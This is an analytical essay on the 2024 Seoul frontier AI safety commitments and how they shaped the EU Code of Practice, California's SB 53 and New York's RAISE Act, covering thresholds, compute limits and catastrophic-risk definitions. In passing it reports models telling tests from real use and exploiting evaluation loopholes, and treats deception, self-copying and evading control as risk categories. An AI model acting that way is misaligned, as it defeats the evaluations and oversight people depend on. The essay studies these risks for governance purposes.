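# The Seoul commitments as a template for binding frontier AI rules

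## What did companies promise at Seoul in May 2024?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by companies about how they will handle severe risks from their most capable AI models. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which followed the first such summit at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models and how it decides whether to proceed with them. It also promised to set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that call for a specified response. As a last resort, it would not build or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

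Three sets of rules with much the same outline have followed the Seoul commitments. The European Union has the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025), California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (in force since January 2026), and New York has the RAISE Act (rewritten in March 2026, in force from January 2027). Whether the Seoul commitments served as a template depends a good deal on their wording, including the qualifiers.

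### The signatories and the meaning of "voluntary"

Sixteen companies signed at the start. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, named nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) from China. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by the research nonprofit METR. On 7 February 2025 the UK government added four names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to 20. The regulatory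 news service MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai.

The only deadline was for publishing the frameworks, due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies met it, and missing it carried no penalty. A civil society tracker cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, judged after the deadline that six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. By late 2025, twelve of the 20 companies had a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of those twelve were among the original sixteen, the same number that the tracker had credited with at least partial compliance. Of the other eight, IBM had only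 summarised its existing governance practices, Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices, and six had published nothing of the kind. Two of those six, Z.ai and Mistral, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular grading of AI companies by an American nonprofit.

Publication is also a fairly weak test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

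Some who welcomed the commitments in May 2024 already saw them as a first step. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in the UK government's announcement that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The British technology ministry was more reserved. Asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

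### Paragraphs I to VIII

The commitments themselves are eight numbered paragraphs. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, reproduces them in full as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Paragraphs I to V cover risk management, VI covers accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders.

Under Paragraph I, companies will assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should look at what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider their own evaluations and those of outsiders, such as independent testers or the companies' home governments.

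*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after deployment. In the simplest kind, a developer gives the model a fixed set of questions, for instance on laboratory work with pathogens, and compares its answers with those of experts. An uplift trial, which is more demanding, estimates how much the model helps novices by comparing a group that attempts a task with it to a group that attempts the task without it. In red-teaming, testers search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Any of these methods could miss a dangerous capability until after release because, according to the report, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

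In paragraph II, companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to assess whether a model has breached them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces one such threshold from Anthropic's framework: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

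The rest of paragraph II is easy to miss, and it is where much of the detail lies:

- Companies will monitor how close a model is to a breach, as well as whether a breach has happened.
- They should define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters.
- They should explain how they decided on the thresholds, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.
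- The thresholds should fit any relevant international agreements that the home government has joined.

The companies did not define "severe". Governments came closest to a definition a day later, in a ministerial statement to which the companies were not party. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* describes the statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union gave two examples: a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight, for example by deception or by copying itself.

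In paragraph III, companies promised to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, which are measures to keep risks within the thresholds. The examples are changes to a system's behaviour and strong security for unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

In Paragraph IV, companies commit to set out explicit processes for a model that meets or exceeds a threshold. They will develop and deploy it further only if they assess that the residual risk, the risk left after mitigation, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot achieve this. This is the strongest promise in the document, and several of the largest signatories have since weakened it in their own policies.

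Even as written, paragraph IV leaves a lot to the company, which sets the threshold, chooses the mitigations and judges what risk remains. The signatories can define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared use capability thresholds, but safeguards usually do not bring a model back below a capability threshold. If a model can help design a pathogen, a filter that blocks its answers reduces the chance that somebody gets that help, but the model still has the ability. A company with capability thresholds therefore seems to need a second standard, for how much remaining risk it will accept, before it can apply paragraph IV. The Seoul commitments do not clearly oblige it to publish one.

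In **Paragraph V**, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments, including ways to check that mitigations remain adequate, and to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards.

Paragraph VI covers internal accountability. The companies promised to follow paragraphs I to V by developing and reviewing internal governance, and by assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. The paragraph does not require a board committee, a named officer or an audit.

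In **Paragraph VII**, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement paragraphs I to VI. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the more detailed material with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

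In paragraph VIII, the companies promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them. The promise is only to explain, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep it by saying so.

The preamble to the eight paragraphs contains a set of side promises, which the companies describe as current best practice. They include:

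- red-teaming, both internal and external, for severe and novel threats
- work towards sharing information
- protection of unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders
- incentives for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- tools that let users recognise AI-generated audio and images
- public reporting of what models can and cannot do
- research on risks to society, and use of AI on the world's greatest challenges

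The preamble also lets companies change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs as the science develops, provided they announce the change and give their reasons. A company that publicly loosens its framework and explains why can therefore argue that it is still acting within the Seoul commitments, though that argument seems harder to make if the company drops a promise altogether.

### Training compute

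The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. That definition is good enough for a pledge, because companies identify themselves by signing. A law needs a threshold that lets developers know in advance whether it covers them, and lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York have all relied on training compute to set one.

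Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, describe two ways to estimate the total. The first starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

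Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that peak in practice. The total is about 3 × 10^25 operations. The second method starts from the model. For a standard language model the common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's learned numbers, chiefly its weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. The factor of six comes from the operations each parameter takes part in for each token: roughly two when the model processes the token and four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens again comes to about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is below the 10^26 in the two state laws but above the 10^25 at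 which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

Training compute appeals to lawmakers for practical reasons. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can potentially verify it, and it tends to rise with both capability and cost. But it is only a proxy. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, and newer systems gain some of their ability from extra computation while answering, which a count of training operations can miss. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny. Evaluations are still needed to determine how dangerous those models are.

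### A pledge, a code and a statute

The Seoul commitments are pledges, so a company that breaks them may lose some reputation and goodwill, but no regulator can fine it for that alone.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are statutes, so they bind the developers they cover with or without their consent. Under SB 53, as quoted by METR, a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, even if it signed nothing at Seoul.

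The EU Code of Practice falls between the two. The binding duties are in the AI Act, and the Code describes one way to meet them. Providers may instead show compliance "via alternative adequate means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing is therefore optional, and the Future of Life Institute is right to call the Code not legally binding. Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but both must still comply with the Act.

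### Seven elements for comparison

The Seoul commitments break down into seven elements, and each can be present, stronger, weaker or missing in the Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

| Element | Place in the Seoul text | Question for a later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preamble | Must the company write and publish one? |
| Thresholds | I, II | Must it fix them in advance and test models against them? |
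| Mitigations | III, V | Must it match safeguards to thresholds and check that they work? |
| Halting | IV | Must it stop if the safeguards fall short? |
| Internal accountability | VI | Must particular people answer for compliance? |
| Public transparency | VII | What must it disclose, and what may it withhold? |
| Outside involvement | I, II, VIII | Must anyone beyond the company advise, test or audit? |

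## How did the promises find their way into law?

On 21 May 2024, the day of the Seoul announcement, EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval and the California Senate passed a bill on the safety of frontier models. Lawmakers had drafted both texts before the companies made their promises, so neither could be a copy of them. The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act came later. Any influence Seoul had on the law should appear in what drafters added after that date.

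### The European Union

The AI Act left most of the detail for later. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the American think tank CSIS compares nine frontier AI texts, describes these duties as broadly worded, with no specific compliance measures. Article 55 does not require a safety framework, thresholds or a decision on whether to go ahead with a model.

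Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill the gap. It requires the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers, to help develop the codes and to take international approaches into account. This requirement gave the drafters a reason to consider the Seoul commitments.

Drafting of the Code began in September 2024. Independent experts chaired the working groups, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on each round. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The third draft had sixteen commitments on safety and security, and the final text has ten. One of the hardest arguments was over outside testing. Companies objected that requiring third-party evaluators went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".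 According to CSIS, the final Code keeps the requirement but waives it if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the provider cannot find adequate experts.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories write a framework, identify and analyse systemic risks, and set criteria for the risks they will accept. They then decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. They also:

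- apply safety and security mitigations
- send the AI Office a report on each model before release
- assign responsibility and resources for managing risk
- report serious incidents
- publish summaries of their framework and model reports where necessary

Most of this will be familiar from paragraphs I to VII of the Seoul commitments.

Legally, the Code remains a voluntary way to show compliance with the binding duties in Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as adequate for this purpose. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have with another method. But the Code's drafters wrote that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could in principle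 find that a provider had followed the Code and still breached the Act.

The Commission lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Nine of these 22 were among the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

### California

California started earlier and with a stricter bill. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. CSIS traces the 10^26 figure to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023.

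SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a model and to be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and it would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and keep the bill's scope up to date. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

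Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. But he did not reject the central idea, and wrote in the veto message, "Safety protocols must be adopted."

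Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a working group on what the state should do instead. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. In the final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for an approach they call "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others can check those disclosures through outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports. They take no position on any particular bill. They note that tobacco and oil companies knew more about the harms of their products than they told the public, and argue that independent assessment might have exposed the gap sooner. The Office of the Governor of California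 (2025) presented the report as a help to policymakers in California and across the country.

When the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) considered SB 53 in April 2025, the bill covered a public computing cluster called CalCompute and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Wiener turned it into a transparency bill only after that vote, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains. The version the Senate first passed therefore lacked what is now the bill's main duty, to write and publish a framework.

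The Assembly then reshaped it twice. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) secured amendments that added capability thresholds, limited the bill to developers with over $100 million in revenue and required annual outside audits from 2030. The amendments of early September went mostly the other way. To meet objections to the bill, they:

- removed the audits
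- raised the revenue limit to $500 million
- took away the Attorney General's power to update the scope
- replaced public reports on the risks of internal use with confidential summaries

The September amendments also renamed the central document from "safety and security protocol", the term in SB 1047, to "frontier AI framework". By then the bill required large developers to comply with their frameworks, whereas the early July version had required them only to write, implement and publish one. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

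### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still rewriting SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. The 2025 text was closer to SB 1047. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the act used much the same test as SB 1047, based on 10^26 operations and $100 million. CSIS also says the text Hochul signed banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

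That text never took effect. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it in the new year, and in this case the amendment replaced the entire text. Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is clearly modeled on SB 53. Both laws list ten topics that a framework must cover, in the same order and in nearly the same words, and they define catastrophic risk identically. But New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and it gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme.

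Illinois seems to be following the same path. In a comparison running to June 2026, CSIS describes the state's SB 315 as "recently approved", but does not say whether the governor had signed it. The bill keeps the basic structure, in which developers write and publish a framework, assess the risks of their models and mitigate them. It also keeps SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths for a catastrophe and its reporting periods of 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The main difference is that SB 315 makes third-party evaluation compulsory, which legislators in California and New York had tried to do before dropping the idea. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills at earlier stages.

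### How much of this came from Seoul?

Resemblance alone cannot show that a law drew on the Seoul commitments, because the commitments themselves built on earlier company policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Once a model reached a stated level of capability, the company needed stronger safeguards before going further, and it promised to pause if they were not ready. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, which rated models from low to critical in several categories of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating after mitigation was medium or lower.

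Five to eight months before the Seoul summit, company policies already included thresholds, mitigations, residual risk and a promise to stop. CSIS thinks the Seoul text probably came from negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. A later law with the same structure could have taken that structure from the Seoul text, from company policies or from both.

A phrase that a law shares with the Seoul commitments may come from an earlier source. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". The same words appear in the preamble to the Seoul commitments, but also in the earlier voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023.

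Many of the same people were involved throughout. Bengio supported SB 1047, welcomed the Seoul commitments and then helped lead the drafting of the Code. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. Largely the same companies and civil society organisations lobbied in Brussels and in the American states. CSIS concludes that the various texts "evolved together", and it gives more credit to Biden's executive order, as the first influential document of its kind, than to any European source. This seems broadly right, but it does not establish how much Seoul influenced each text.

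The Seoul commitments probably influenced the Code directly, although the evidence is circumstantial. The Code's stated objectives refer to the AI Act and not to Seoul. But Article 55 of the Act accounts for only some of the Code's ten safety commitments, those on evaluation, mitigation, incidents and security. The Code also requires signatories to write a framework, set criteria for acceptable risk, decide whether to proceed, and assign responsibilities and resources. All of these requirements have counterparts in the Seoul commitments. The drafters are unlikely to have ignored those commitments, which were only four months old when drafting began, because the Act directed the AI Office to consider international approaches. Still, they could have found most of the same elements in the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

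The evidence is more mixed for SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues mention the Seoul commitments three times in the California report. They cite them as support for public transparency, with further detail for trusted actors; as an attempt to open up companies' safety practices; and as a sign of global concern about the security of model weights. Each time, they list the commitments alongside other instruments, such as the AI Act or the G7's code of conduct. They do not recommend writing the commitments into law. They find that existing approaches, including Seoul, leave important parts of transparency uncovered, and they advise California to harmonise with those approaches where appropriate.

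The references to Seoul become vaguer as the bill moves forward. The findings at the start of SB 53 credit the expert report and do not name Seoul. The analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) prepared for the final hearing in September does not name Seoul either. It lists SB 1047, the AI Act and the expert report as the bill's inspirations.

Supporters of SB 53 instead referred to voluntary commitments in general. *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to test their models and "establish robust safety and security protocols", and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, used almost the same words. Adam Billen told legislators, in testimony published by CalMatters, that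 the bill would be the first law to hold companies to their public promises on testing and transparency.

The press release may refer to the Seoul commitments. All four companies it mentions had signed them, and a commitment to establish safety protocols fits Seoul better than the 2023 White House commitments, which did not include a safety framework. But it fits the companies' own policies equally well. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the link explicit by pointing readers to the Seoul text. It came out two months after Newsom signed the law, though, so it reveals little about which documents the drafters consulted.

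The history of the thresholds is better evidence, and it suggests a source other than Seoul. Thresholds are perhaps the most distinctive element of the Seoul commitments, yet Wiener's early July version did not require them. When the Assembly committee proposed adding them, it based its case on two company documents that the expert report had quoted. In one, Google disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. In the other, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The committee reasoned that thresholds were already "ubiquitous" among developers, and that outside experts could test models against them to check what a company reported.

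The committee also pointed to Anthropic for the original revenue limit. The company had mentioned the figure of $100 million in a proposal for transparency rules that it published on 7 July 2025, nine days before the hearing. In a later letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example.

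Strong evidence shows that Californian legislators meant to make voluntary commitments binding, but the evidence that they worked from the Seoul text is weak. The duty to write a framework also has a more direct precedent in the safety protocol of SB 1047, which Wiener had proposed before the Seoul summit.

New York's amended RAISE Act is clearly based on California's SB 53, and any influence from the Seoul commitments probably came through that law. The evidence of Seoul's influence on Illinois is even weaker, consisting only of its law's similarity to the other state laws.

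Seoul probably mattered more indirectly, by making safety frameworks common enough for a legislature to require them. In finding (l) of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature says the major developers have "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", which it treats as the industry's own standard of good practice. It says a law is still needed because "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. New York's legislators repeated the finding almost word for word, changing "reporting" to "information".

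That description would have been hard to defend in May 2024, when only three of the Seoul signatories had detailed policies of this kind. By late 2025, twelve companies had one. Some of the other nine might have written a policy anyway, as their models became more capable and their competitors published theirs. But all nine had promised at Seoul to write one by February 2025, and no law required it by then.

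## Which companies, models and risks do the rules cover?

The Seoul commitments cover only the frontier models of the 20 companies that signed them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did not sign, so the commitments don't cover its models, however capable they are. They also exclude signatories' older and weaker models, because the text that AGORA reproduces defines frontier AI as only those models at least as capable as the most advanced.

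The commitments define frontier models by comparison with the most advanced models, so the definition keeps up with the technology but is hard to apply. Taken literally, it would let a company whose best model was a year behind its rivals' claim that it had no frontier model to assess. The signatories did not appoint anyone to decide which models qualify. They also left "severe risks" undefined, so each company chooses which risks its framework covers.

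The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more specific than the Seoul commitments. Their compute thresholds differ, and only the state laws also use revenue as a criterion. The three laws differ most in the risks they cover.

### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to models with "high-impact capabilities". The *Code of Practice* quotes the Act's definition: capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Seoul wording is very similar, though the Act's came first. To make the test workable, the Act also presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a provider that disagrees has to contest the presumption.

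A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. The rules apply regardless of the provider's revenue, and Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established.

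The nine chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement accompanying the final Code, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon no longer single out the most advanced models, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to consider raising the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and using tests based on capabilities.

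Arithmetic supports their concern. A developer using the hardware assumed earlier (10,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations per second) would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. With 100,000 of these chips, it would take about three days.

France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April it had still not committed to an update, and observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers'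 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Several of those models may come from the same company, so it is unclear whether the number of providers has already passed 15. The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, but the threshold appears to have stayed at 10^25.

The Code relaxes some requirements within this group. Small and medium-sized enterprises, and "small mid-caps" just above them, may give less detail in their reports to the AI Office. Companies also need not arrange outside testing or publish summaries for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must not create materially different risks. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code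 came out, even if it never went through the Code's own assessment, as long as there is no good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

### What counts as a systemic risk?

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which includes the businesses that build on the model. The Act does not set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

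Signatories of the Code must always assess four specified risks, listed in its Appendix 1.4:

- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, in which a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

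Signatories must then look for other risks, starting with a list of those their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, mental health and the environment, as well as concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Signatories should draw on outside research, what they know about similar models, past incidents and near misses, and anything the AI Office has told them.

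Next, the signatory assesses whether each risk on the list meets the Act's three conditions. It also considers how quickly harm could unfold, how hard it would be to reverse, and where the risk might come from, such as the model's abilities, a tendency to deceive, or the tools and infrastructure the model can access. If the signatory concludes that a risk is systemic, it must analyse that risk in the same way as the four specified ones.

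This process is broad, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, which could rule out many risks. For example, a provider might find that its chatbot worsens some users' depression. Mental health is among the Code's examples, but if much weaker chatbots have the same effect, the provider could reasonably conclude that the risk is not systemic. The open-ended part of the Code therefore leaves companies much of the discretion they had under the Seoul commitments. They have much less discretion over the four specified risks, which they must assess.

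The Code's list of four risks does not bind providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, but the AI Office would presumably want to know why a provider had left one of the four out.

### Compute and revenue in the state laws

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at a task) or other material modification.

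A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much compute, so the law can apply before a model is finished. A start-up that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model is probably not covered, because the definition refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". This is arguable, though, because the compute count for a modified model includes the original training run.

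Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares the same owner, so a small laboratory can qualify because of its parent company's revenue.

Smaller frontier developers have far fewer duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They do not have to write a framework, and the civil penalties for breaking these transparency rules apply only to large developers. California also forbids every frontier developer to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. This protection covers risks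 from any of the company's foundation models, including those below 10^26 operations.

The rest of SB 53 no longer covers those smaller models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their exclusion among the September 2025 amendments that narrowed the bill. In the final text, reproduced by AGORA, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future that may require new legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without going back to the legislature.

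The two state laws differ slightly in scope. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and the work of Empire AI, a research computing consortium. SB 53 has no comparable geographic clause and no exemption for universities, though federal law and conflicting terms in federal contracts take precedence over it.

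### What counts as a catastrophic risk?

The two states limit their laws to catastrophic risks, with a definition in several parts. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage property worth more than $1 billion. Finally, the incident must involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

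- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final version halves the number and includes serious injuries, which makes it easier to meet. But legislators also added exclusions. A risk does not count if it comes from:

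- information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model
- lawful activity of the federal government
- a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm

Lost share value does not count towards the $1 billion either. Other intangible property does, so the destruction of valuable data could qualify.

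The condition about human oversight probably excludes the most cases. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital network, then directs the attack step by step. The model is acting under human supervision, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition, even if more than 50 patients die. A court might decide that a criminal's supervision is not "meaningful", but the legislators probably had autonomous attacks in mind. The Code clearly covers this case, because its definition of cyber offence includes making attacks easier for malicious actors.

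The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a model carried out 2,000 unrelated thefts of $1 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

The table compares the risks covered. In the state column, each one must also meet the threshold for deaths, injuries or damage.

| Risk | The Code | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
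| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents | Expert-level help to create or release a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale attacks, whoever directs them | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evading its developer's or user's control |
| Manipulation | Distorting beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or among key decision-makers | Not a category of its own |
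| Other harm to health, rights or society | Included if the signatory finds the risk systemic | Only killing, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model |

The state definition is more precise than the EU's, but its numbers specify only how severe the outcome must be. Neither law gives a probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a developer still has to judge whether a one in a thousand chance of 51 deaths qualifies.

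### Internal use

A company can use a model for its own coding or research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. At Seoul, companies promised to assess risks across "the AI lifecycle" and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model. The commitments do not mention internal use or define "deploy", so it is unclear how far they apply to internal use.

The state laws are more explicit about internal use. They define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. But their definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from the developer's own use of a model, and a large developer's framework must cover that risk, including the chance that a model circumvents oversight. A company also becomes a frontier developer by training a model, even if it never releases one.

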